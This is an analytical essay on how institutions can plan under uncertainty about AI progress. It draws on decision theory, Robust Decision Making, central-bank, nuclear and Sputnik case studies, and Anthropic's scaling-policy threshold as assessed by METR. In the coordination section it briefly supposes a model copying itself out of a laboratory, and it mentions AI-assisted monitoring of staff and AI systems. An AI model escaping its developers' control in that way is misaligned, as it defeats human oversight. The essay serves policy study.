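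In the worked table, suppose the chance of fast progress is 50% and the institution will learn in six months whether progress is fast or slow. If it waits and progress is slow, it loses nothing. If progress is fast, it slows down six months late and loses 40 plus *d*, the extra loss from the delay. The expected loss from waiting is 20 + *d*/2, which is lower than the 35 it expects to lose by making a permanent choice now if *d* is less than 30. Slowing down now reduces the loss from fast progress by 60, so waiting is better if the delay removes less than half of that benefit.

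But the institution could also slow down now and return to its old plan if progress is slow. The expected loss from doing this is 20 + *c*/2, where *c* is the loss from six months of unnecessary slowing. At even odds, the institution should risk whichever mistake would cause the smaller loss.

Temporary measures can therefore make sense at much lower probabilities than permanent ones. Suppose the chance of fast progress is 20%, *d* is 40 and *c* is 5. The expected loss is 12 for a temporary slowdown, 16 for waiting, and 20 for the best permanent choices, which are keeping the plan and reallocating. A permanent slowdown would become the best permanent choice only if the probability passed 50%.

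With AI, both acting and waiting can be irreversible. This weakens the usual option-value argument for doing nothing, which relies on examples where only acting is irreversible. A funder that closes a research programme may find that its staff have left when it wants to restart. A laboratory that pauses may permanently lose its lead to a less careful competitor, and a legislature may find a hasty law hard to repeal.

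Waiting can be as irreversible as acting. If an institution waits and a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, nobody can recall the copies. A benefit system takes years to build, so a government that starts only after layoffs begin won't have one ready when people first need it. Keeping a plan while gathering evidence is also a choice, and an institution that does so should ask which options it will lose before the evidence arrives.

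The Federal Reserve faced this problem in 2008. It had been cutting interest rates but paused by June because inflation was rising. When the financial crisis worsened in September, it quickly cut them almost to zero. Jefferson thinks the committee was more willing to act forcefully because it could soon be unable to cut further. Uncertainty about a crisis might normally be a reason to keep some cuts in reserve, but a cut that came too late could have been much less useful.

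Waiting is valuable only if useful information will arrive in time and the institution will act on it. If a regulator expects the next report on AI progress to be as disputed as the last one, it may wait six months, lose *d* and learn little.

### Testing plans against many futures

The table has two futures and known losses, but real institutions face many possible futures and uncertain losses. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed Robust Decision Making, a practical way to compare plans without agreeing on a forecast. A plan is "robust" here if it does reasonably well across many futures, which is a broader aim than having the best worst case. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how a water agency in Southern California used the method.

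The first step is to list the plans, goals and uncertainties. The Inland Empire Utilities Agency already had a 25-year plan, which relied on using 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water and did not account for climate change. The agency and RAND chose six uncertain quantities, and counted the plan as failing if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original estimate.

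Next, analysts run each plan through a computer model under many combinations of assumptions. The agency's plan failed in about 120 of 200 futures.

The third step is to find out what the failures have in common. Only three of the six quantities mattered. The plan failed if rainfall fell by at least 10%, less of the rain soaked into the ground, and climate change reduced imported water more than expected. If any of the three didn't happen, the plan generally did well enough.

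Finally, the planners revise the plan, test it again and weigh the gains against the drawbacks. When the agency kept the same early investments but added a review every five years, with extra measures if supply was falling too far behind demand, the number of cases in which the plan failed dropped to about 30. The agency chose a version that also expanded water recycling and storage early on, which reduced the number to 25. A larger package would have prevented almost all the failures but been harder to carry out.

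A similar exercise on the worked table would start with the assumption that slowing down limits the loss from fast progress to 40. If the true figure is 55, slowing down is the best choice only when fast progress is more than 80% likely, and at 60 or more, reallocating is always better. An institution considering a slowdown may therefore learn more by studying what a slowdown would achieve than by commissioning another forecast.

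The results depend on which futures the analysts include. Suppose someone adds a future in which less careful rivals overtake an institution that slows down, with losses of 50 for keeping the plan, 90 for slowing down and 60 for reallocating. A worst-case planner would now reallocate instead of slowing down, even if the new future is very unlikely, so anyone who dislikes a recommendation can look for a future that reverses it.

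For some problems, the facts determine every possible future, but nobody can draw up a complete list of possible futures for AI. Barlevy gives the example of a hiker who wakes up in a forest exactly a mile from a straight road but doesn't know in which direction. Mathematicians can work out the route with the shortest worst case, about 6.4 miles, because they know every place the road could be.

Defenders of Robust Decision Making can reply that forecasts have the same weakness, and that it is harder to see in them. Before the US Congress renewed a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance in 2007, the Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office both estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money. But both assumed that without the guarantee, Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 assumptions across thousands of model runs and found that the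 guarantee would save taxpayers money at almost any other level of compensation.

The method's developers chose these examples, so the examples are weak evidence of how often it helps. But the insurance case shows that when the list of futures is visible, a critic can point out a missing one, and the analysts can add it and rerun the test. Once the analysts know which conditions make a plan fail, they can also ask how likely those conditions are. Regulators may find it easier to agree on whether a dangerous capability could arrive before their testing office opens than on when AGI will arrive.

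A plan that fails in 120 of 200 futures doesn't necessarily have a 60% chance of failing, though, because the analysts chose which futures to run. The results also depend on how good the model linking plans to outcomes is. If the model leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up AI research, analysts could run thousands of futures and miss the most important one.

*Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025), an essay, assumes that experts and decision-makers are both sure to be surprised, and recommends using several models and continuing to learn. An institution can also consider a few futures more extreme than any of its models predicts, much as a forecaster can reserve some probability for "none of the above". It will probably find that every plan fails in at least one of these futures, and will then have to decide which failures it can accept.

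## What did other institutions do after being surprised?

The Bank of England began planning for a wider range of outcomes after it failed to foresee the inflation of 2021–2022. Germany closed nuclear plants after the Fukushima accident in Japan, while most European countries with nuclear power kept theirs running and re-examined them. The United States moved money into science and education after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. These cases are well known partly because the responses were so large, so they are a poor guide to what surprised institutions usually do.

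### The Bank of England widens its range

The Bank of England sets UK interest rates and aims for 2% inflation. Inflation peaked at 11.1% in late 2022, more than 8 percentage points above the Bank's forecasts from mid-2021, according to the Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026). The Bank at first assumed the rise would be temporary. The Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review of its forecasting record?* suggests that the Bank relied too much on the assumption that businesses and households would keep expecting low inflation.

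In 2023 the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. His review, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024), found that the typical error in the Bank's one-year inflation forecasts had risen from 0.64 percentage points in 2015–19 to 4.60 between the second quarter of 2021 and the third quarter of 2023. The European Central Bank and Sweden's central bank had slightly larger errors, at about 5 points each, and Canada's central bank had the smallest, at 3.07.

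Bernanke mostly blamed global shocks, such as the jump in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine, because so many central banks had made similar forecasting errors at the same time. But banks that use similar models will also make similar errors, and he accepted that any faults in method were probably shared across the profession.

The Bank later tried to separate the errors caused by shocks from those caused by faults in its forecasting. Its staff reran old forecasts using the actual path of energy prices, which removed about half of the error at the peak. Other global factors explained most of the rest. The staff could not fully explain why inflation then stayed high, and after 2022 the Bank's medium-term forecasts of inflation and wages were repeatedly too low.

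Bernanke had found that the staff started each forecast from the previous one and made small changes. This habit can cause such runs of misses because it can hide a change in how the economy works. They also used outdated software and were so busy producing the next forecast that they had little time to study why earlier ones had failed.

His main advice on uncertainty was to use more scenarios, which describe what would happen if, for example, energy prices rose by 20%, or if the Bank were wrong about how strongly interest rates affect spending. He also advised the Bank to drop its fan charts, which surround the central forecast with shaded bands that widen over time. He thought they had weak conceptual foundations and that the public took little notice of them.

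The Bank's own record shows how badly bands can fail. In 2015–19 its forecasts one and two years ahead were typically off by about 0.6 points, so a miss of 8 points was about 13 times the usual size. If errors followed a bell curve of that width, a miss that large would essentially never happen. A scenario can describe a future with no precedent in the recent data, but scenarios usually come without the probabilities an institution needs to minimise its expected loss.

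Bernanke also criticised forecasts that rested on assumptions the forecasters did not believe. In August 2022 the Bank predicted high inflation and a long recession, partly because its rules required it to assume that the government would not help households with their energy bills. Most people expected the government to help. AI forecasts that assume no deliberate slowdown can mislead planners in the same way.

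The Bank of England (2024) promised to act on all 12 of Bernanke's recommendations. *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times* (Dhami, Goldby and colleagues, 2025) describes the new approach. Previously, the central forecast represented the rate-setting committee's best collective judgement. Now it is a "reasonable baseline" that most members accept, and they consider it alongside scenarios and other evidence. The Bank has kept the fan charts for now, but it bases their bands only on past forecast errors and describes the balance of risks in words.

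The next energy shock soon tested these changes. In February 2026 the Bank of England expected inflation to fall to 2.0% by the third quarter. Conflict in the Middle East then pushed up energy prices, and the Bank's April *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) raised that forecast to 3.3%. It also presented three scenarios without calling any of them central. They put inflation in the second quarter of 2027 at 2.9%, 3.2% and 5.6%.

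Oil was cheaper by July, and that month's Bank of England *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) restored a central forecast, with inflation at 2.6% in the third quarter of 2027. The Bank now considered April's worst energy shock less likely, and its new adverse scenario assumed a smaller one. Energy prices then rose again. The November *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) predicted inflation of around 5% by the middle of 2027, much closer to April's worst scenario than to the other two.

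So the Bank had considered a future much like the one it now expects, but narrowed the range of futures it considered when the news improved. It left interest rates at 3.75% in April and July and raised them to 4% in November. Nobody can yet tell whether the scenarios led to better decisions than a single forecast would have. The Bank had also tried publishing alternative forecasts after a review in 2012, but never systematically.

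Evaluations of the old forecasts are fairly favorable. The Bank of England found that no alternative it tested would have done better overall between 2015 and 2025. A simple model that extends inflation's past pattern made errors about 20% larger one year ahead, but did equally well two and three years ahead. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) also found the inflation forecasts accurate compared with common benchmarks. Most of these forecasts predate the reforms, so they can't show whether the reforms worked.

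Outside economists disagreed about Bernanke's advice. In *The Bernanke Review*, a collection of responses edited by Aikman and Barwell, Robert Wood of Pantheon Macroeconomics called the advice a huge missed opportunity. Tomasz Wieladek of T. Rowe Price warned that scenario-based guidance on interest rates might lead investors to demand higher returns for holding UK assets.

### Germany and its neighbours after Fukushima

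On 11 March 2011 a tsunami about 14 metres high struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The plant's owner, TEPCO, had prepared for about 6 metres. The water knocked out the power that ran the cooling systems, and three reactors melted down.

In 2008, TEPCO's own engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Managers had this forecast but asked for more research instead of building defences, so their failure was mainly one of planning.

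Only months before the tsunami hit the Fukushima nuclear plant, Germany had decided to let its 17 reactors run for an average of 12 more years. Three days after the tsunami, Chancellor Angela Merkel suspended that decision, and the government then ordered the seven oldest reactors to close for three months. Germany's Reactor Safety Commission reported in May that German plants were better protected than Fukushima against flooding and power loss, but at the end of June parliament voted to close eight reactors permanently and the rest by 2022.

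Merkel's best argument was that if a country as technically advanced as Japan could misjudge a risk so badly, Germany should trust its own estimates less. That is a good reason to doubt the estimates, but it does not show that closing the plants was better than improving them. A 2002 law had already scheduled a phase-out by the early 2020s, so the 2011 vote largely restored an older plan.

*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha, 2022) uses hourly data from power plants to estimate what would have happened if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. The paper estimates that the phase-out cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution.

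By a rough calculation, the reactors would have had to be more than ten times as dangerous as past accidents suggest to justify this. By 2011 the world's nuclear plants had operated for about 14,500 reactor-years and had two accidents on the scale of Fukushima or Chernobyl. At that rate, ten reactors would have such an accident about once in 725 years. The Japanese government estimated in 2016 that Fukushima would cost ¥21.5 trillion, then about €175 billion. The expected cost of an accident at the ten reactors would therefore be about €0.24 billion a year, less than a tenth of the lowest estimate for the phase-out. An accident in a densely populated part of Germany could cost far more, but even if it cost ten times as much, the expected cost would still be slightly below that estimate.

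The European Union tested its nuclear plants while they kept running. In these "stress tests", which began in June 2011, operators assessed what would happen if an earthquake or flood exceeded the level their plant was built for, or if the plant lost all power or cooling. National regulators checked the answers, and teams from other countries then reviewed the regulators' work. As in Robust Decision Making, engineers could work out how high the water would have to rise before the cooling failed without agreeing on the probability of a flood.

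The European Commission published the results in October 2012. No regulator had found a technical reason to close a plant immediately, but almost all the plants needed improvements. Operators of 54 reactors had not applied current standards for earthquake risk, for example, and 32 reactors lacked filtered vents to release pressure safely in an accident. The Commission estimated that upgrades to all 132 reactors in the EU would cost €10 billion to €25 billion. By the economists' figures, Germany's phase-out would cost that much in one to eight years. But the upgrades reduce the risk of an accident by an unknown amount, while closing a reactor removes most of it.

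The tests also had weaknesses. They had no pass mark, so a plant could not fail outright, and operators made the first assessments of their own plants. Improvements were slow as well. The French regulator gave the electricity company EDF until the end of 2018 to install an extra, well-protected diesel generator at each reactor, then extended the deadline to the end of 2020.

Germany found its decision to close its nuclear plants hard to reverse. When Russia cut gas supplies in 2022, the government kept the last three reactors open, but only until April 2023. Their operators had spent years preparing to close and had no fresh fuel on order. Countries that had kept their plants running could still close them later.

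### The United States after Sputnik

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Most Americans had assumed that their country led the world in technology. US intelligence analysts were less surprised, because they had written in March that the Soviet Union was capable of launching a satellite before the end of the year. As at Fukushima, the forecasters had not managed to prepare everyone else.

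After Sputnik, the budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, rose from about $40 million to $134 million in a single year. Within a year of the launch, Congress had also created the space agency NASA and passed the National Defense Education Act, which provided about $1 billion over four years for student loans, graduate fellowships and the teaching of science, mathematics and languages. Congress could act so fast partly because the law's main sponsors, Carl Elliott and Lister Hill, had wanted federal aid for education for years when Sputnik brought them enough votes to pass it.

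The education spending was based on weak evidence. Politicians and scientists often said that the Soviet Union was training two or three times as many scientists and engineers as the United States. The historian David Kaiser traced this claim in *The Physics of Spin* (2006) and found that people had ignored the caveats in the original research. The Soviet totals included many correspondence students, and most of the people counted were engineers, often with narrow training.

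The spending nevertheless paid for much useful research and training, though it is hard to say how much of this would have happened without Sputnik, because there is no comparison case. The expansion also overshot. Universities trained many more physicists during the 1960s, then federal support fell just as they were looking for work. Because a doctorate takes years, the supply of physicists kept growing after demand had fallen. Kaiser reports that at one 1971 meeting, 1,053 physicists competed for 53 jobs.

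Sputnik also made the Soviet missile programme look more advanced than it was. The rocket that launched it could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States, but its success was weak evidence of how many the Soviet Union would build. In August 1958 US intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 long-range missiles by 1961 or 1962. Politicians and journalists began to warn of a "missile gap", often treating estimates of what the Soviet Union could build as forecasts.

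President Eisenhower resisted some of the pressure. Advisers had proposed about $44 billion of extra spending over five years, more than half of it on fallout shelters, and he rejected most of the shelter programme. Spy planes had found no sign of a large missile force, but he would not reassure the public by revealing the flights.

By September 1961, analysts had used satellite photographs to lower their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, so the forecast of 500 was at least 20 times too high. The United States still went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary who oversaw most of the expansion, said in 1967 that better information about Soviet plans would have made such a large arsenal unnecessary. By around 1970 the Soviet Union had more land-based long-range missiles than the United States. Historians disagree about how much of the Soviet expansion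 was a response to the American one.

### Lessons for institutions surprised by AI

An institution can take longer to diagnose a surprise if it has a quick measure that it can easily undo. The Bank of England took about three years from the peak of inflation to announce its new approach, but it could keep adjusting interest rates while it investigated. Germany's response was faster but less well informed. It made a permanent decision less than four months after the Fukushima accident and hardly used what its own safety experts had found in the meantime. The three-month reactor closure could have been a good temporary measure if the permanent decision had depended on those findings.

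A surprised institution should also find out whether anyone predicted the event. Better forecasts would have helped TEPCO little, because its managers ignored the ones they had. The Bank could not have known that Russia would invade Ukraine, but it could have tested what would happen if businesses and households stopped expecting low inflation. In AI forecasting, some people extended the right trends and were ignored, while almost nobody predicted how soon AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem.

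AI differs from these cases most in how soon the next surprise may come. About four years passed between the Bank's two energy shocks, so its reforms were largely in place for the second. The sea did not rise while engineers were studying the flood defences, but AI time horizons, at their recent pace, would grow about 20-fold in the 16 months that the European stress tests took.

A shorter interval also makes it harder to learn from mistakes. The Bank has to wait three years to check a three-year forecast, and economists needed years of data to estimate what Germany's phase-out had cost. An institution planning for AI will often have to revise its plan before it knows whether the last revision worked. This is a reason to prefer measures that expire unless someone can still justify them.

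Evidence about AI R&D acceleration is also harder to get, because the companies hold much of the best evidence. By contrast, statisticians publish inflation figures every month, and the US government could photograph Soviet missile sites. Before it had those photographs, analysts who had seen an impressive demonstration but not the factories expected far too many missiles. With so little evidence, they could as easily have expected too few.

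## Can an institution decide in advance how it will respond?

An institution can settle part of its response in advance by choosing which indicators to watch and what it will do when they reach a set threshold. Getting people to agree that a threshold has been reached is harder. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met a threshold for AI R&D acceleration in its own safety policy. Outside evaluators thought it plausible that the company had already met it by mid-July.

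### Signposts, triggers and lead times

The water agency in Southern California made a plan of this kind when it agreed to review its supply every five years and take extra measures if supply fell too far behind demand. The gap between supply and demand was its signpost, an observable quantity that shows which possible future is occurring. A trigger is the value of a signpost at which an institution has committed to act. Such a plan also needs an action to take, someone to judge whether the signpost has reached the trigger, and a date for reviewing the whole plan even if nothing has happened. If the plan names no judge, the people who would have to pay for the action usually decide whether it is due.

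Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways, a method that Dutch water researchers published in 2013, links these parts into a sequence. Planners first work out each measure's tipping point, the conditions under which it stops being good enough. For a dyke, this might be a certain sea level. They then map the measures that could take over at each tipping point. Finally, they choose the first measures, preferring ones that keep several later options open, and place a trigger ahead of each tipping point.

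The trigger has to come early enough for the next measure to be ready. Suppose a government office tests AI models on tasks that its own staff can check, and expects these tests to become useless once models can handle tasks 16 times as long as today's. Its next measure, a secure laboratory with outside specialists, takes eight months to set up. If task lengths double every four months, they will double twice in that time, so the office must start when they are 4 times today's. In general,

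trigger = danger level / 2^(*L*/*t*)

where *L* is the time the action takes and *t* is the doubling time.

*L* has to include every delay between the event and the finished action. If the office gets its measurements two months late and its minister takes two months to approve the money, *L* is 12 months and the trigger falls to twice today's level. If *L* is more than 16 months, the right moment to start has already passed.

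The doubling time is a forecast and may be wrong. If it falls to two months just as the office reaches its trigger of four times today's level, the laboratory will open four months late. An office that fears a doubling time of three months should start at about 2.5 times today's level. If doublings then take six months, the laboratory will be ready eight months before anyone needs it. The office can reduce this waste by taking cheap steps first, such as choosing a site at twice today's level, and signing the building contract later.

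A trigger can also be a probability. If preparing needlessly would lose an institution *c*, and preparing late would lose it *d* more than preparing in time, it should start once the chance of needing the preparation passes *c*/(*c* + *d*). In the earlier example of a temporary slowdown, *c* was 5 and *d* was 40, so the trigger is 11%.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two ways to meet its threshold for automated research. The first is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second, which the company calls "dramatic acceleration", requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without much help from AI, and twice as fast as the quickest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of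 models. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. At twice the pace, the gain in a year would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

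An earlier version of the threshold was less clear. When Anthropic revised the text in April, it explained that readers could have taken the threshold to mean either doubling the pace of progress or doubling the productivity of researchers. In a July note, METR (2026) used the amount of code Anthropic produced to estimate that AI had multiplied its researchers' productivity by 2.33 to 2.66, under one set of assumptions. METR listed reasons why this might be too high, such as wordier code and code that was barely worth writing. Still, if the threshold referred to productivity, Anthropic might already have passed it, even though the company put the overall speed-up of its research "well short of" twofold.

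Once it meets the threshold, Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security research and to log all critical AI development, using AI to search the logs for signs of trouble from staff or AI systems. It also plans to test its models' behaviour systematically, improve its internal attempts to break its own safeguards, and publish reports that an outside expert reviews. The plans do not include a pause. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic has committed to pursuing the relevant goals on a public roadmap. Anthropic describes those goals as ambitious, not as hard commitments.

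### What METR found

METR published two reports on 5 November. For the main one, the equivalent of 2.5 full-time METR staff worked inside Anthropic for the 11 weeks to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

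The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that since October 2025 this score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about task difficulty, most of which fitted the data about equally well, gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

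Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the unreleased internal models rule out the view that Anthropic's Mythos model was a single jump, after which progress continued at its old rate. Someone looking only at public models could still hold that view. Brinsa reports more cautiously that the internal models made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump.

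METR also had to work out what had caused the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal emoji polls, staff estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times faster, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

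Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could disclose any removals and whether a finding depended on the missing material. According to the report, Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. The missing evidence would not necessarily settle the matter, because much of it had several plausible interpretations even for those who saw it.

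The second report concerned Anthropic's August assessment of its models as of 15 July. Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but still found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

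The company's position then changed quickly. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared successive versions of the documents that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 26 October | Anthropic warns investors that it may not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It adds that this has already happened once, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
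| 5 November | METR publishes its two reports |
| 9 November | Anthropic judges, with some uncertainty, that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has not met the threshold |
| 10 November | It announces that it has met the threshold, because of what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress |

The last two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the company's research is heading.

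### Had Anthropic crossed the line?

Cotra concluded on 6 November, from METR's report and the wording of the policy, that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and at Anthropic leaned towards thinking that it had not crossed it by 15 July. Both views could be right if Anthropic crossed it in the nearly four months between those dates.

Nobody can tell from the public figures whether the true factor was above 2. If the upper part of METR's estimate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there was about a 40% chance that it was. The index also compares Anthropic's models with their own past, so a slow stretch before late 2025 would exaggerate the later acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, it got a factor of only 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores showed, in which case 1.9 is too high.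 Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the comparison with them misleading.

But an early-warning threshold is supposed to start preparations, so it matters little whether the factor was 1.97 or 2.03. If preparing late is eight times as bad as preparing needlessly, as in the example of a temporary slowdown, Anthropic should act once there is an 11% chance that the factor exceeds 2. With the same uncertainty as in METR's estimate, that chance reaches 11% when the measured factor is about 1.6. Allowing for doubt about which assumptions are right would lower that figure further. By this test, the August estimate was well above the level at which Anthropic should start preparing, whether or not the true factor exceeded 2.

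Anthropic was right to allow for expectations in its policy. A benchmark trend speeds up only after the research behind the new models has happened, so a company that waits for the trend will always act late. But the policy sets no deadline for the expected acceleration. Under a literal reading, a company that was sure in 2023 that AI would one day double the pace of progress had already met the threshold. A better version would include a period and a probability, such as an even chance of a doubled pace within six months. The November filing didn't identify the models or give the size or date of the acceleration that Anthropic expected, so outsiders won't be able to check whether it was right.

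### Who should judge?

Anthropic judged whether it had crossed its own threshold while preparing to sell shares. It had reasons to lean either way, since rapid acceleration might attract investors but admitting to it could bring costs and unwelcome attention. There is no evidence that either motive changed its conclusion. But "less than a factor of 2" suggested a wider margin than an estimate of 1.97 does, and the public learned of the difference only because METR had read both versions.

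In a May review of Anthropic's previous risk report, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR considered a staff survey weak evidence and thought the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. Six months later, Anthropic met its threshold through acceleration rather than full automation.

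An embedded evaluator is still not an independent inspector. Anthropic invited METR and could refuse its requests. METR lives on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but the companies it works with give it access and free use of their models, the Associated Press reports in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. One remedy would be to give the full evidence to a public body that keeps it secret. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena the evidence.

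Outside judgement also takes time. METR's verdict on the models of 15 July came 16 weeks later, and time horizons double in about 16 weeks at the recent pace. The testing office would have to halve its trigger to allow for a delay this long. Evaluators who work inside a company all year could shorten the delay. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic is willing to accept such evaluators whatever its competitors do. Anthropic would take most other steps to slow AI progress only if the whole industry did.

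The plan was weakest on what to do once the threshold was met. After announcing that it had met the threshold, Anthropic said it was evaluating the implications and would report further. Some of the work was already complete. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it set a goal in February of finding weaknesses in its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. It met that goal in October, three months ahead of schedule. If it had waited for the threshold before starting, the same seven and a half months of work would have finished in June 2027. Other measures may take longer. Anthropic has become sceptical that isolated computer networks, one of its security ideas, are feasible within the next one to two years.

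### Plans that stop at the company's door

Even a well-designed company trigger does not settle how other institutions will respond. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that laboratories have clear triggers for their own precautions but no shared ones, and no agreed plan for when prevention fails. Suppose a model copies itself out of a laboratory but cannot improve itself further. The laboratory, the cloud company that hosts the copy and the government would have to work out their roles during the emergency, without knowing what the others intended.

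Mengesha proposes a public registry of response plans. An independent panel would write scenarios, and laboratories, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file what they would do, what threshold would trigger it and what resources they would use. The registry's staff would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Those who filed good plans might get public contracts or computing power, and those who failed to act on their own triggers could forfeit a bond.

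Other fields already have parts of such a system. Under the International Health Regulations, countries must report certain outbreaks within a fixed time. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for nuclear incidents, so officials in different countries don't have to argue about terms during an accident. These systems developed over decades, mostly for events with clearer boundaries than AI incidents.

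The diagnosis is better supported than the proposed remedy, a registry of laboratories' plans. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which groups that didn't know where a catastrophic threshold lay stopped contributing enough to avoid it, even though everyone preferred to avoid it. Laboratories could learn from a registry what the others had promised, which helps only if they believe the promises, but they still wouldn't know where the danger lies. Nobody has tried a registry with AI companies, and filing plans could become a paperwork exercise.

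Anthropic has promised to follow its stricter recommendations for the industry if it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. If every laboratory makes that promise and none can see what the others are doing, none will follow the stricter recommendations. A registry with outside checks might still help with this specific problem by giving laboratories the confidence they need.

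The laboratories would also need a common measure. Anthropic's index gave a factor of 1.9 and the version with all developers gave 1.4, so a shared trigger of 1.6 would have been reached on the first but not the second. Sarma and colleagues recommend that laboratories agree on standard ways to track how much of their research AI does. They expect individual laboratories to be reluctant, because the figures could help competitors and attract regulators, and think that voluntary agreements or government help may be necessary.

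### Forecasting the next milestone

Sarma and colleagues want institutions to have concrete triggers for rethinking their assumptions, such as AI that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research.

A trigger of this kind needs precise wording. If a project of several weeks means 120 hours of skilled work, and the 27-hour horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported keeps doubling every 3.6 months, models would reach 120 hours at a 50% success rate in about July 2027. At an 80% success rate, assuming the usual fourfold gap between the two horizons, they would get there in about February 2028, seven months later. A trigger for rethinking is also not enough, because the institution still has to decide what it will do if it changes its mind.

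Sarma and colleagues argue that annual assessments will be too slow if very capable AI arrives before 2030. They recommend following several leading indicators in real time and holding forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones. Milestones six to 24 months away would suit most triggers, since many preparations take about that long. In 2025, forecasters did much better on questions in this range than on longer-range ones, and questions in this range would also let them learn quickly from their mistakes.

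A panel needs about 32 unrelated outcomes to tell a good forecast of 15% from a bad one. If it answers eight questions a quarter, it will have 32 answers within a year. But if the errors within a quarter have a correlation of 0.3, eight answers count as only about 2.6 independent ones, and the panel needs about three years, even if errors in different quarters are unrelated.

Sarma and colleagues also want forecasts that depend on what the institution does. A ministry that knows a dangerous capability has a 20% chance of arriving within a year still knows little about whether a new testing office would help. It would learn much more from two forecasts of the harm from that capability, one with the office and one without. These paired forecasts are harder to score, because only one of the two futures will happen.

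### Objections to deciding in advance

Once a measurement has consequences, people have a reason to manipulate it. A laboratory that would be worse off for exceeding a certain score can choose easier comparisons, delay a test or avoid publishing. Measures also become less useful even when nobody manipulates them. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, and Kinniment and colleagues warn that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

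Using several measures helps, provided the institution decides beforehand how to combine them. Suppose each of three independent measures gives a false alarm 10% of the time and misses a real danger 30% of the time.

| Act when | False alarms | Missed dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Any measure reaches its trigger | 27% | 3% |
| At least two do | 3% | 22% |
| All three do | 0.1% | 66% |

Requiring every measure to agree before the institution acts would be a serious mistake if missing a danger is worse than a false alarm. Using several measures helps less when they share faults, as AI benchmarks do. Evaluators can also keep their test questions secret and replace them often. A plan can include a rule for when measurement fails, such as requiring a laboratory that can no longer show it is below a threshold to act as if it had crossed it.

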